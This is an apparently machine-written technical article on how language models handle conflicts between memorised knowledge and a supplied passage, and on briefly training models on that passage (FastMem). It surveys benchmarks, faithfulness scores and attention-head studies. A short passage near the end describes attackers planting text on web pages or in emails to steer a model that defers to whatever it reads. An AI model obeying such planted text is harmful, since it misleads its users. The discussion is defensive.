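# Making language models follow a supplied passage by briefly training them on it

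## Memorised knowledge, supplied passages and training at the moment of use

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It can answer a question using its weights, the billions of numbers set by training on a vast body of text, or its prompt, the text that a user or program gives it at the moment of use. The prompt may include a passage that contains the answer. The weights and the passage usually agree, but when they disagree, models often answer from the weights. One proposed remedy is to train the model on the passage for a few seconds before it answers.

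*FastMem* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which proposed briefly training chat models on a supplied passage, gives an example of a passage that contradicts a model's memorised knowledge. A Wikipedia passage records that in August 2016 the Olympic bronze medallist Sakshi Malik became brand ambassador of Beti Bachao, Beti Padhao, an Indian government campaign on behalf of girls. The experimenter replaces Malik's name in the passage with Tamara Drasin's, changes nothing else, and asks the model who the ambassador is. A model that follows the passage answers Drasin, while one that relies on what it absorbed from Wikipedia during training answers Malik.

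A model's *parametric memory* is the knowledge it learned in pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text, and holds in its weights. The *passage* is the reference text that comes with a question, from a user or from a retrieval system (a search program that fetches documents for the model). A *knowledge conflict* occurs when parametric memory and the passage give different answers to the same question. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) set out the problem in this form in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, and *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) treats it as one line of work in a wider field. *Context faithfulness* is the degree to which answers follow the passage, whether or not the passage is true. *Prior strength* is how strongly the unaided model favours its memorised answer, measured by the probability it gives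 that answer.

In the Malik example, the answer faithful to the passage, "Drasin", is false, and the true answer is "Malik". In practice, people mostly want faithfulness when the passage is newer or more specialised than anything in the model's weights, so that following it gives the right answer. Researchers nevertheless test with false passages because, with an unaltered passage, reading and remembering lead to the same name, and a correct answer doesn't show which the model did. Swapping the name makes the two answers differ, but a high score then also measures obedience to wrong text. Zhu and colleagues assume that the passage is accurate and up to date, but concede that a retrieval system may fetch one that is neither.

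### How researchers build and score a conflict

The Malik item comes from NQ-SWAP, a test set built on Natural Questions, which pairs questions people typed into Google with Wikipedia passages. NQ-SWAP uses the swapping method of Longpre and colleagues. Their program keeps only questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. It then replaces every mention of that answer with another answer of the same type, drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset.

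Random swaps produce some odd passages. Longpre and colleagues graded a sample of 80 to 100 items and found 84% of the swapped passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. A human reader asked to mark the answer picked the substitute in 82% of cases, compared with 91% for the original answers. A perfect score is therefore not a sensible target. Swapped dates give the worst results. In one NQ-SWAP passage on American conscription, the draft runs from 1940 until the "7th century".

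Longpre and colleagues score a model only on the questions it answered correctly with the unaltered passage. They sort its answers to the swapped version into the original answer, the substitute and anything else. Their memorisation ratio is the number of original answers divided by the total number of originals and substitutes. A model that gives 50 substitutes, 20 originals and 30 other answers has a ratio of 20/70, or 0.29. The ratio leaves out the 30 other answers, although they also fail to follow the passage. Zhu and colleagues report plain accuracy, which is the share of responses that contain the substitute. This rule is lenient. On the conscription item, it counted as correct a response that repeated a sentence from the passage and added that the exact date was missing but must be some time after the 7th century.

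MemoTrap tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a memorised string of words. It was an entry in a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. Each of its 936 items asks for a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending, such as a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". In the original version the model writes nothing, and this item counts as correct if the model gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", so guessing yields 50%. Zhu and colleagues turned the items into written multiple choice and put the instruction where the passage normally goes. Given "Call a spade a" and the candidates "knife" and "spade", the model has to print "knife". Neither version sets a passage against a memorised fact, so success on MemoTrap is weaker evidence about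 reading passages than success on NQ-SWAP.

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built ConFiQA to look more like the output of a retrieval system. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores them in the form subject, relation, object, and chose popular subjects so that models would have firmly memorised facts about them. GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words containing the true fact, and they then replaced the object, along with its aliases and inflected forms. They worked in this order because a model asked to write the false version directly might have contradicted it. The passage about Kyiv is an ordinary description of the Ukrainian capital, except that the city is "located in the northwestern part of the continent of South America". Asked for the continent, a faithful model answers South America, and a "stubborn" one, in the paper's terms, answers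 Europe.

ConFiQA has three parts of 6,000 items each. The Kyiv item belongs to the single-step part. Questions in the other two parts need a chain of two to four facts, of which one is false in one part and all are false in the other. In one item where all are false, the passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question is who the head of state of Moore's country is. The faithful answer is Komšić, and the memorised answer is Charles III.

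A response counts as faithful only if it gives the passage's answer without negating it and without also giving the original answer. For example, one passage credits *The Silmarillion* to Hikaru Nakamura. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, replied that J.R.R. Tolkien wrote the book, "not Hikaru Nakamura". A search for Nakamura's name alone would have counted this reply as faithful. Such differences in scoring make percentages from different papers hard to compare, even when the passages come from the same source.

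### What a step of training changes

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The next-token loss of a text is a sum over its tokens, in which each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

loss = −Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and less likely tokens add more. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average loss per token. Suppose a model reads the swapped passage as far as "Olympic bronze medallist" and then assigns probabilities to the next three words, once before training on the passage and once after. The numbers in this example are invented, and each word is one token.

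| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamara | 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Drasin | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| was | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Sum | | 7.131 | | 1.139 |
| Perplexity | | 10.8 | | 1.5 |

A perplexity of 10.8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among about eleven equally likely tokens. Almost all of the surprise comes from the name. The sum does not involve the question, so training that lowers it makes the model better at predicting the passage, but only experiments can show whether the model's answer also changes.

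The tool for lowering the loss is the gradient, a list with one entry for each weight that gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient step moves every weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

With a step size of 0.001 and a gradient of 2, one training step changes a weight of 0.300 to 0.298. Pre-training repeats such steps over enormous amounts of text, while training on a single passage takes between one step and a few dozen.

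It need not touch every weight. The usual language model is a transformer, a stack of layers with two main parts each. Attention carries information from one token to another. The feed-forward network, or FFN, then processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector of numbers that stands for the token by one matrix, passes the result through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size:

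output = φ(x·W₁ + b₁)·W₂ + b₂

Here x is the token's vector, φ is the non-linear function, and b₁ and b₂ are constants learned in training. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the middle stage is typically four times as wide as the vector. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the two matrices of a single FFN then contain about 134 million weights.

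*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that the first matrix of an FFN holds keys, each of which responds to some pattern in the preceding text, and that the second holds a value for each key, which raises the probability of the tokens that usually follow the pattern. A key that responds to mentions of the Beti Bachao campaign might have a value that favours "Sakshi". This is one interpretation of the arithmetic, and a real fact need not be stored in a single key-value pair. Even so, the conjecture is why FFNs interest people who want to alter a model's knowledge, and it has guided the choice of what to train. FastMem, for example, updates only the last FFN.

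The other common choice is a LoRA adapter, a small trainable addition to weight matrices that themselves stay frozen. *BaLoRA* (2026), which builds on the method, writes the output of an adapted matrix W as

y = W·x + B·A·x

If W turns d numbers into k numbers, then A has r rows and d columns, and B has k rows and r columns, where r, the rank, is much smaller than either d or k. For example, if the rank is 1, A is (0.5, 0.5), and B is a column holding 0.2 and 0, then A reduces the input (1, 3) to 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. B expands this to (0.4, 0), which is added to the output of the frozen matrix W. With rank 1, other inputs change only the size of this correction, not its direction. A rank of 8 allows eight independent directions.

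A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has only 65,536, or one for every 256. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than full training. B starts at zero, so a new adapter leaves the model's output unchanged. After training, an engineer can add the product B·A into W, so that answering takes no extra computation, or keep it separate and detach it later.

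### From dynamic evaluation to training on retrieved text

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights on the input at hand before the model answers. Reading a prompt also changes a model's internal state temporarily, but Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, do not count the temporary states of ordinary inference as learning. They require that information from the input modify something writable that the system then uses. That can be an external memory or the model's weights, and test-time training covers the cases where the weights change.

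In language modelling, the idea goes back to dynamic evaluation, which Mikolov and colleagues proposed in 2010 and Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017) developed in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*. Their procedure cuts a long test text into short segments, five words each in the word-level experiments. The model predicts each segment with its current weights, and this prediction is scored. A gradient step on that segment then updates the weights before the model predicts the next one. The update also pulls the weights back towards their pre-trained values, so the effect of older segments fades.

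The method makes use of repetition in text, since a name that has occurred once in an article is likely to occur again. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, it reduced the perplexity of a strong model of the time from 66.1 to 44.3. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) applied it to transformers. Both papers measured how well the model predicted the rest of a text and did not test it on answering questions.

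In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) train the model on the texts most similar to each test text, retrieved from the Pile, a collection of 210 million text sequences. The model takes one gradient step on each of up to 50 of these neighbours (more steps if a text is too long to process at once), starting with the most similar. It then predicts the test text and returns to its original weights. Across 22 kinds of text, training on 50 neighbours reduced the prediction loss per byte by about 20%, with most of the gain coming from the first 20 neighbours. On computer code, the reduction exceeded 60% for models that had seen little code in pre-training.

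Hardt and Sun also tried putting the neighbours into the prompt, which helped in a few cases but not much overall. This early comparison of prompting with training was unfair to prompting, because the models were small (the largest had 1.3 billion weights), their prompts had room for only some of the retrieved text, and nobody had trained them to use it. The standing objection to training on the neighbours is the computation it requires. A *Reproducibility Report* (2025) on the method covered only subsets of the data because training took so long.

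Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* that similar texts also tend to repeat one another. If the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's age and number of children, a search for the nearest texts may return two sentences about his age. Their selection method picks one sentence on each. In all this work, the training text was meant to improve prediction in general and did not particularly conflict with what the model had learned. Training on a passage because it contradicts parametric memory is a harder use of the same technique.

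It also matters whether the system keeps the update afterwards. Hardt and Sun discard theirs after every test text, a practice that Niu and colleagues call episodic. The alternative is to keep the changed weights, or a stored adapter, for later questions. One round of training can then serve many answers, but errors can build up, and a harmful update can spoil many answers rather than just one.

Three kinds of damage come up in the experiments: overfitting, forgetting and poor locality. *Overfitting* on a passage means fitting its exact wording so closely that the model does worse at everything else, including questions about the passage. *Forgetting* is the loss of knowledge or skills the model had before the update. *Locality* is the degree to which an update leaves answers to unrelated questions unchanged.

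### Text only, weights only, text plus weights

An experimenter can give a trainable model the Drasin passage in three ways. With *text only*, the passage is in the prompt and the weights don't change. With *weights only*, the model is trained on the passage and then given the question alone. With *text plus weights*, the model is trained on the passage and also has it in the prompt. FastMem uses *text plus weights*, with the full passage in the prompt after training.

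The comparisons between these conditions answer different questions. Suppose a model gives the faithful answer to 60 of 100 questions with text only, 20 with weights only and 70 with text plus weights. The weights-only score suggests that training stored the passages poorly. But for a user who would paste in the passage anyway, the relevant comparison is between 60 and 70, and training adds ten faithful answers. A paper that compared only 70 with 20 would show the value of including the passage in the prompt, but would not show what training contributed.

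With weights only, the passage takes up no room in the prompt, and many questions about one document can share a single update. That saving requires the system to keep the update, and the update's locality then matters for every other question the model receives in the meantime.

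## When models answer from memory, and when they should

Training a model on a passage takes time and can damage the model, so it is worth doing only when putting the passage in the prompt isn't enough. Longpre and colleagues raised the question of whether the prompt is enough in 2021, using models that are now several generations old. Current models accept a short false statement almost every time, but they accept longer false passages much less often.

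### How often current models override a passage

The simplest way to make a passage conflict with a model's memory is to put one false sentence before a question. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tried this on five models with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, such as who directed *The Dark Knight*. A program randomly picked a wrong answer of the right type and wrote it into a confident sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

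In a harder version, the model first answered the question unaided. With that answer still in the conversation, it was then told that a new source disagreed and given the false sentence. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the false sentence. "Obscure" questions are the third whose subjects have the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "famous" questions are the third with the most.

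| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

A famous subject alone made almost no difference to how often Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence, and neither did an earlier answer about an obscure subject. When the subject was famous and the model had already answered about it, the rate fell to about 71%. The earlier answer had this effect only when it appeared in the conversation as the model's own turn. When the prompt only told GPT-5.5 what it had said, the model still followed the false sentence 98% of the time.

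These figures overstate how easily a supplied text overrides a firm memory, because the models often had no firm memory of the answer. Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%. Random substitution also produced some absurd claims. Llama 4 Maverick rejected the claim that Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, was the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

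Models score lower on full passages. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 39 open models the original and falsified versions of passages from ConFiQA, the test set that places Kyiv in South America, and told them to answer only from the passage. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 85.5% of the questions correctly with the original passages and 42.1% with the falsified ones. The best score on falsified passages was 54.2%, from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B with its reasoning mode on.

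Not all of the other 58% of cases were answers from memory, because Gemma declined to answer 13% of the falsified questions. Some of its wrong answers may also match neither the passage nor its memory. The task probably explains much of the gap between this result and the 98% and 99% above. Those results came from single sentences that state the answer outright, while a ConFiQA passage places it among about 100 words, and many ConFiQA questions need a chain of facts.

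Zhang and colleagues also deleted or blurred the evidence in each passage and told the models to reply "I don't know" when the passage was insufficient. Of the 39 models, 35 were clearly more prone to answer without evidence than to decline when they had it. All of them sometimes gave the correct answer even though the passage no longer supported it, which suggests they were answering from memory, and in most model families the larger models did this more often. Reasoning before answering can make models more likely to answer without evidence. Qwen3.6 27B did so in 28% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 57% with it on.

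### Familiar names help even when the answer is in the text

A low score on falsified passages could mean that the model recalled a stored answer, or that it reads unfamiliar material less well. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two explanations. They took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions on each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each article, replacing the real people, places, organisations, numbers and dates with invented ones.

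Written rules kept each new version coherent. For example, if an article reports fourteen casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the replacement numbers must also add up. An AI agent drafted the annotations and questions, and 15 people checked them over about 200 hours, correcting almost half of the question-answer pairs. Some questions ask for a fact stated in the text, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or other inference. Further versions of the articles change only the names, only the numbers and dates, or a random fraction of all the replaceable details.

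All nine models did worse on the fictitious articles. On reasoning questions whose answer changed with the replacements, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop on any one kind of question was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo model on inference. When the replacements left the correct answer unchanged, only three of the nine models showed a significant drop on reasoning questions. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy, at 95.7% on the real articles and 92.3% on the fictitious ones, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

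Longer reasoning did not remove the gap between scores on real and fictitious articles. A version of OLMo-3 that reasons step by step scored 15 points higher than the ordinary version on the real articles but only 12.6 points higher on the fictitious ones. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 at medium and high.

When the models answered questions about the invented space programme incorrectly, they rarely gave the true facts about Apollo, as they would have if they had ignored the document and answered from memory. Among failed reasoning questions, 1.0% to 3.2% of answers repeated the real fact, depending on the model. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps a model reason over a text in some way beyond supplying the answer, but they do not identify the mechanism.

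This is weaker evidence about knowledge conflicts than it may appear, because the people and places in a fully fictitious article do not exist, so parametric memory holds nothing that directly contradicts what the text says about them. Conflicts arise in the partly replaced articles, where a real person may have an invented employer. Accuracy on these articles fell as the replaced share rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the remaining familiar names disappeared. The models therefore did worse when real and invented facts were mixed than when everything was invented, which is consistent with conflict lowering accuracy beyond the effect of unfamiliarity. The low rate of recalled answers comes from the fully fictitious articles, so it cannot show how many of the extra errors in the mixed ones were memorised answers.

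### How training produces strong and weak priors

The difference between famous and obscure subjects in the table fits earlier findings. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou found that models tend to keep their own answer when they assign it a high probability, and to adopt the retrieved text's answer when they assign their own a low one. In a 2023 study, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick used prompts that gave the wrong capital for a country, such as London for Poland. The more often the country appeared in the training data, the more likely the model was to answer with the real capital.

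In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals test on 31 models and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. In 17 of the 31, the memorised answer was also more common for frequently mentioned countries. This effect disappeared in Qwen3 14B and 32B, possibly because they were trained on so much text (reportedly 36 trillion tokens) that they know even the rarer capitals well. Small models seemed faithful to the prompt partly because they did not know the facts. GPT-2, for example, could not name the author of any book in the test even when the prompt contained no false statement, so it had no memorised answer to give instead of the one in the prompt.

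The prompt's wording mattered at least as much. With the same model and false statement, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that begins "Of course, the capital of" changed Qwen3 14B's rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Prior strength therefore can't fully explain the results, and a faithfulness score from one prompt template may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with another.

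In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) investigated why training on ordinary text would teach a model to rely on a passage about an obscure subject but not on one about a famous subject. To control all the training data, they trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. Each fact appeared in several paraphrases, and the training text, test passages and test questions never shared the same wording, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising strings.

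The model was tested repeatedly during training in three ways. The first test measured recall, using questions about people in the training data with no passage in the prompt. The second measured reading, using a passage about someone who was not in the training data, mixed with paragraphs about two other people who were also not in it. The third used a passage about a person from the training data with the facts altered, and recorded whether the model answered from the passage or from memory.

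When each training document contained one paragraph per person, the model learned to answer from memory but not from a passage. No fact was repeated within a document, so looking back at earlier text did not help the model predict the next one. The researchers then put two paraphrased paragraphs about each of three people into every document, in random order. The model could now easily predict the second mention of a birth city from the first, and it learned to answer both ways, first from the passage and later from memory. But when the passage contradicted its memory, the model followed the passage even for facts it recalled with high confidence.

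Real text contains mistakes, so the researchers next altered facts in the first of the two paragraphs. Altering 1% of them was enough to reverse the preference as training went on, probably because copying from a paragraph with 1% of its facts wrong predicts the later mention correctly at most 99% of the time. Once recall does better than that, relying on memory lowers the loss, so gradient descent pushes the model toward it. As the model relied more on recall, it also lost much of its ability to read, and by the end it answered only 31.5% of questions about strangers from the passage in front of it.

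Varying how often each person appeared repaired most of this damage. In a further set of documents, a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely, with the tenth most common person appearing a tenth as often as the most common one. The model could not memorise the details of rare people well enough to do without the text, so training kept reinforcing its use of the text. With the same 1% of errors, its accuracy on strangers rose to 84.0%. With 10% of errors, it rose from 14.1% to 57.4%, which is still poor.

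This model behaved much as large ones do. When a passage conflicted with its memory, it came to favour memory for the most common 5% of people but followed the passage throughout training for the rarest 5%. This required both unequal frequency and errors, because without any errors the model mostly followed the passage, regardless of its confidence. In Kim and colleagues' account, a model overrides a passage because its training data sometimes contained errors about facts it had already learned.

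The causal evidence comes from a very small model and an artificial world. For real models, the researchers could only check whether the same sequence appears. In Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training, reading emerged before recall, and a preference for the passage gradually became a preference for memory. By the end of pre-training, when the two conflicted, the 6.9-billion-weight version gave the memorised answer 87% of the time and the passage's answer 5% of the time.

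Later training can undo this. After instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to respond to requests, the same Pythia model gave the memorised answer in 18% of conflicts and the passage's answer in 78%. Kim and colleagues also changed their small model's preference by training it for 500 more steps on data with more or fewer errors. They suggest that developers could use noisier data for systems that search the open web and cleaner data for systems that use curated legal or medical sources. Such training changes how much a model relies on passages in general but gives it no information about any particular passage.

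### Where in the network the choice happens

Each layer's attention has several heads that work in parallel, each moving different information between tokens. In 2024, Jin, Cao and colleagues proposed that some of these are "memory heads", which promote the memorised answer, and others are "context heads", which promote the answer in the prompt. If so, switching off the memory heads should make a model follow its passage.

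Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the division does not hold across different kinds of text. They asked the small model Gemma 2B about capitals, set the output of one attention head at a time to zero, and measured how the probability of each answer changed. They did this once with a single false sentence in the prompt and once with a coherent false passage.

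With the single sentence, Li and colleagues picked out the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer, which makes them memory heads by the older definition. With the coherent passage, removing two of these heads lowered that probability instead. Removing one of the two raised it by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage. The same head had promoted the memorised answer in one prompt and the passage's answer in the other. They call this superposition, and their method JuICE, which steers answers by adjusting heads, takes it into account.

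Adjusting more attention heads can help less, even when each adjustment helps on its own. With a coherent false passage in the prompt, Gemma gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Adjusting the most effective head raised this to 0.12 and adjusting the top three raised it to 0.24, but adjusting the top ten raised it only to 0.14. A head's effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so changing an early head can alter what a later one does.

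Instruction tuning might build a new mechanism for resolving conflicts or change the strength of the existing one. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with about 3 or 4 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They scored each head by how far a small change in its output would move the model from one answer towards the other. Eight or nine of each base model's ten highest-scoring heads were also in the top ten of its tuned version.

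Silencing five context heads in the base models reduced the share of replies that followed the prompt by 31 percentage points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. Silencing five random heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect on average. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning turns existing heads up or down rather than rewiring the mechanism.

But the change was in the opposite direction to the one Kim and colleagues found. When given only a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, the base models followed it in 65% to 87% of cases and the tuned ones in only 22% to 37%. When a longer passage supported the claim with details, such as Messi's selection in the NBA draft, both versions followed it at least 88% of the time.

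In Fouilhé and colleagues' larger sample, tuning seems to have no uniform effect. It lowered the rate of memorised answers by an average of 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family, but raised it by 21 points in one tuned version of Mistral's Ministral-3 and lowered it by 5 in another. The prompt format may also matter. Pandere and colleagues gave their tuned models plain text without the chat format these models expect, and the resulting scepticism is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of the commercial chat models that accepted single false sentences almost every time.

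The influential heads are mostly in the upper half of the network. FastMem does not change them, since it trains only the last FFN, which comes after every attention head. If FastMem changes which answer the model gives, it must do so by changing how the model turns their output into a word.

### When the passage ought to win

A model should most clearly defer to a supplied passage when a fact has changed since its training. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, Argentina held the men's football World Cup from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model trained before that final can name the current champions only if it relies on the text in its prompt. Similarly, if a company's private documents show that its refund period has changed from 30 days to 14, a model should answer an employee's question about the new policy from those documents rather than from what is usual elsewhere.

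The case against deferring to a passage is that it may be wrong or planted. If a model defers to whatever it reads, an attacker who can place text on a web page or in an email can control what the model tells its user. The skepticism that Pandere and colleagues measured depended on how fully a claim was argued, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. That skepticism gives some protection against a crude one-line falsehood but little against a well-written one, and it can lead a model to reject a true update because the update is brief.

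Whether a model should defer to the passage also depends on the request. In *Task Matters* (2025), Sun, Bai and Dredze kept the conflicting knowledge fixed and varied the task. They began with contested questions and recorded which answer each model consistently gave. One question was about the cause of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributes them to a boulder from an asteroid impact, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity caused them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

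The tasks included copying a sentence from the passage, answering from the passage alone, answering from memory with the passage present as a distraction, and reporting both views. Contradictions between the passage and the model's memory hardly affected copying, but they lowered scores on every task that required knowledge, whichever source the model was supposed to use. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with its memory.

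The opposite failure, following the passage when instructed to answer from memory, was larger. Given that instruction, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its earlier answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. These scores count the earlier answer as correct, but on contested questions the other answer also has real support. The fall to 33.7% therefore measures failure to follow the instruction, and many of the answers marked wrong may be defensible.

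Clear instructions work better against cruder falsehoods. When Jeripity Venkata told models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6% of the time and Claude 8%. DeepSeek V3 still followed it 71% of the time. A user who knows which source to trust can often say so instead of training the model, but a retrieval system usually has no information on whether the page it has fetched is reliable.

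Some ways of strengthening the passage interfere less with memory than others. Sun and colleagues added explanations to passages that plausibly contradicted the model's memory. They found that the explanations helped when the model was supposed to use the passage and hurt when it was supposed to use memory. Repeating the passage to the same length also helped with the passage-only task, but did much less harm to the memory task. Plain repetition is therefore a useful baseline for judging more elaborate remedies, including training.

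Conflicts can also distort faithfulness scores when a model does the grading. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommends treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. A response repeated this advice faithfully, but the judge, GPT-4o, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and human graders was 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.90 between the humans. The sample is small, but such errors would systematically understate how often a model follows false passages.

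Trying to make models more truthful can make them less faithful to the prompt. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested methods that aim to bring out a model's knowledge more reliably by adjusting its internal activations or output probabilities, without retraining it. They put altered facts in the prompt and asked questions that depended on them. For instance, if the prompt says that Stan Lee created the television show *WWE Velocity*, the correct answer to a question about the creator's spouse changes from Linda McMahon to Joan Lee.

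Given three worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 followed the altered facts on 68.5% of such questions. A method called TruthX raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 37.6% to 54.2%, but lowered its score on the altered facts to 26.7%. Three other methods lowered the altered-facts score to between 50% and 52%. Strengthening the model's reliance on memory apparently made it less likely to follow the prompt.

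Trust may not explain the whole drop, since one of the methods also lowered the model's TruthfulQA score, and the questions require several steps of reasoning that any change to the model could disrupt. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so newer models may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that a method can improve answers from memory while harming answers from a passage, so testing only one would not reveal the tradeoff.

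Training a model on a passage pushes it toward the passage and away from its memory, whether or not the passage is true. The next-token loss doesn't measure truth, so a gradient step makes a planted falsehood more probable just as it does a correct updated fact. Someone therefore has to decide before training whether to trust the passage.

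## How FastMem memorises a passage before answering

FastMem trains a model on the passage for about a second, then has it answer the question with the passage still in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues published it in November 2024 as the first version of this idea for instruction-tuned models, the kind used as chat assistants. Hardt and Sun had earlier trained base models, which accept raw text, on retrieved text. Chat models are designed for input in a fixed conversational format, and part of FastMem's design deals with that.

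### Why lower perplexity might help

The idea came from a comparison between Natural Questions and NQ-SWAP, its version with swapped answers. Zhu and colleagues measured the perplexity of two chat models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B, on the shortest stretch of each passage that contained the answer. Both models had higher perplexity on the swapped answers, and their accuracy fell from 84.5% to 59.1% for Llama and from 82.9% to 71.9% for Qwen. Zhu and colleagues inferred that training a model on the passage first, which lowers its perplexity, might also raise its accuracy. They expected this training to weaken the conflict with the model's memory and make the model concentrate its probability on fewer words.

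The comparison doesn't establish this, because swapping the name makes the passage surprising and also makes it contradict what the model remembers. If the memory causes the wrong answers and the surprise is only a by-product, training could remove the surprise without correcting the answers. Some swaps also produce odd passages, which could raise perplexity and lower accuracy even if memory played no part.

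Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, showed that a model can memorise a text and still fail to answer most questions about it. They trained Llama 2 7B repeatedly on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 until its perplexity on them reached 1, meaning that it predicted almost every word with certainty. The share of questions it could answer without the articles rose from 9.5% to only 27.6%. Before this training, it had answered 72.2% with the article in its prompt. Accuracy kept rising as perplexity fell, so the two are related. FastMem also keeps the passage in the prompt, so this result is a reason for caution about the motive for memorising the passage more than evidence against the method.

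The probabilities themselves show why the answer need not benefit. If x is the text the model trains on and y is the answer, then

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x)

Training on x raises P(x), the denominator in P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x). The answer y therefore becomes more probable given x only if P(x, y) grows by a larger factor than P(x), as Xu, Chen and Yin (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*. If P(x) doubles while P(x, y) grows by half, the probability of the answer falls by a quarter.

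For one small training step there is a more practical condition. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, approximate the effect as

new log P(y | x) ≈ old log P(y | x) + step size × (gₓ · g_y)

Here gₓ is the direction in which moving the weights makes the text more probable, and g_y is the direction that makes the answer more probable. When the two point broadly the same way, their product is positive and training on the text also makes the answer more probable. Hu and colleagues computed the product for Llama 3.1 8B on questions and answers from specialist fields such as medicine, in 400 batches of 50, and found it positive 98.75% of the time. However, none of these questions came with a passage that contradicted the model's memory. The approximation also fails when training steps are large.

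Xu and colleagues trained small adapters on each prompt with a fixed step size and measured the loss on the correct answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the loss went from 2.21 to 2.19 after one step, then rose to 5.85 after two and 11.50 after five. Qwen3 32B's loss barely changed. On SQuAD, a reading test with the passage in the prompt, the overlap between a 3-billion-weight Llama's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.708 to 0.653 after five steps. FastMem trains a different part of the network with much smaller steps, so it won't necessarily fail in the same way, but the limits it places on training are clearly needed.

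### From passage to answer

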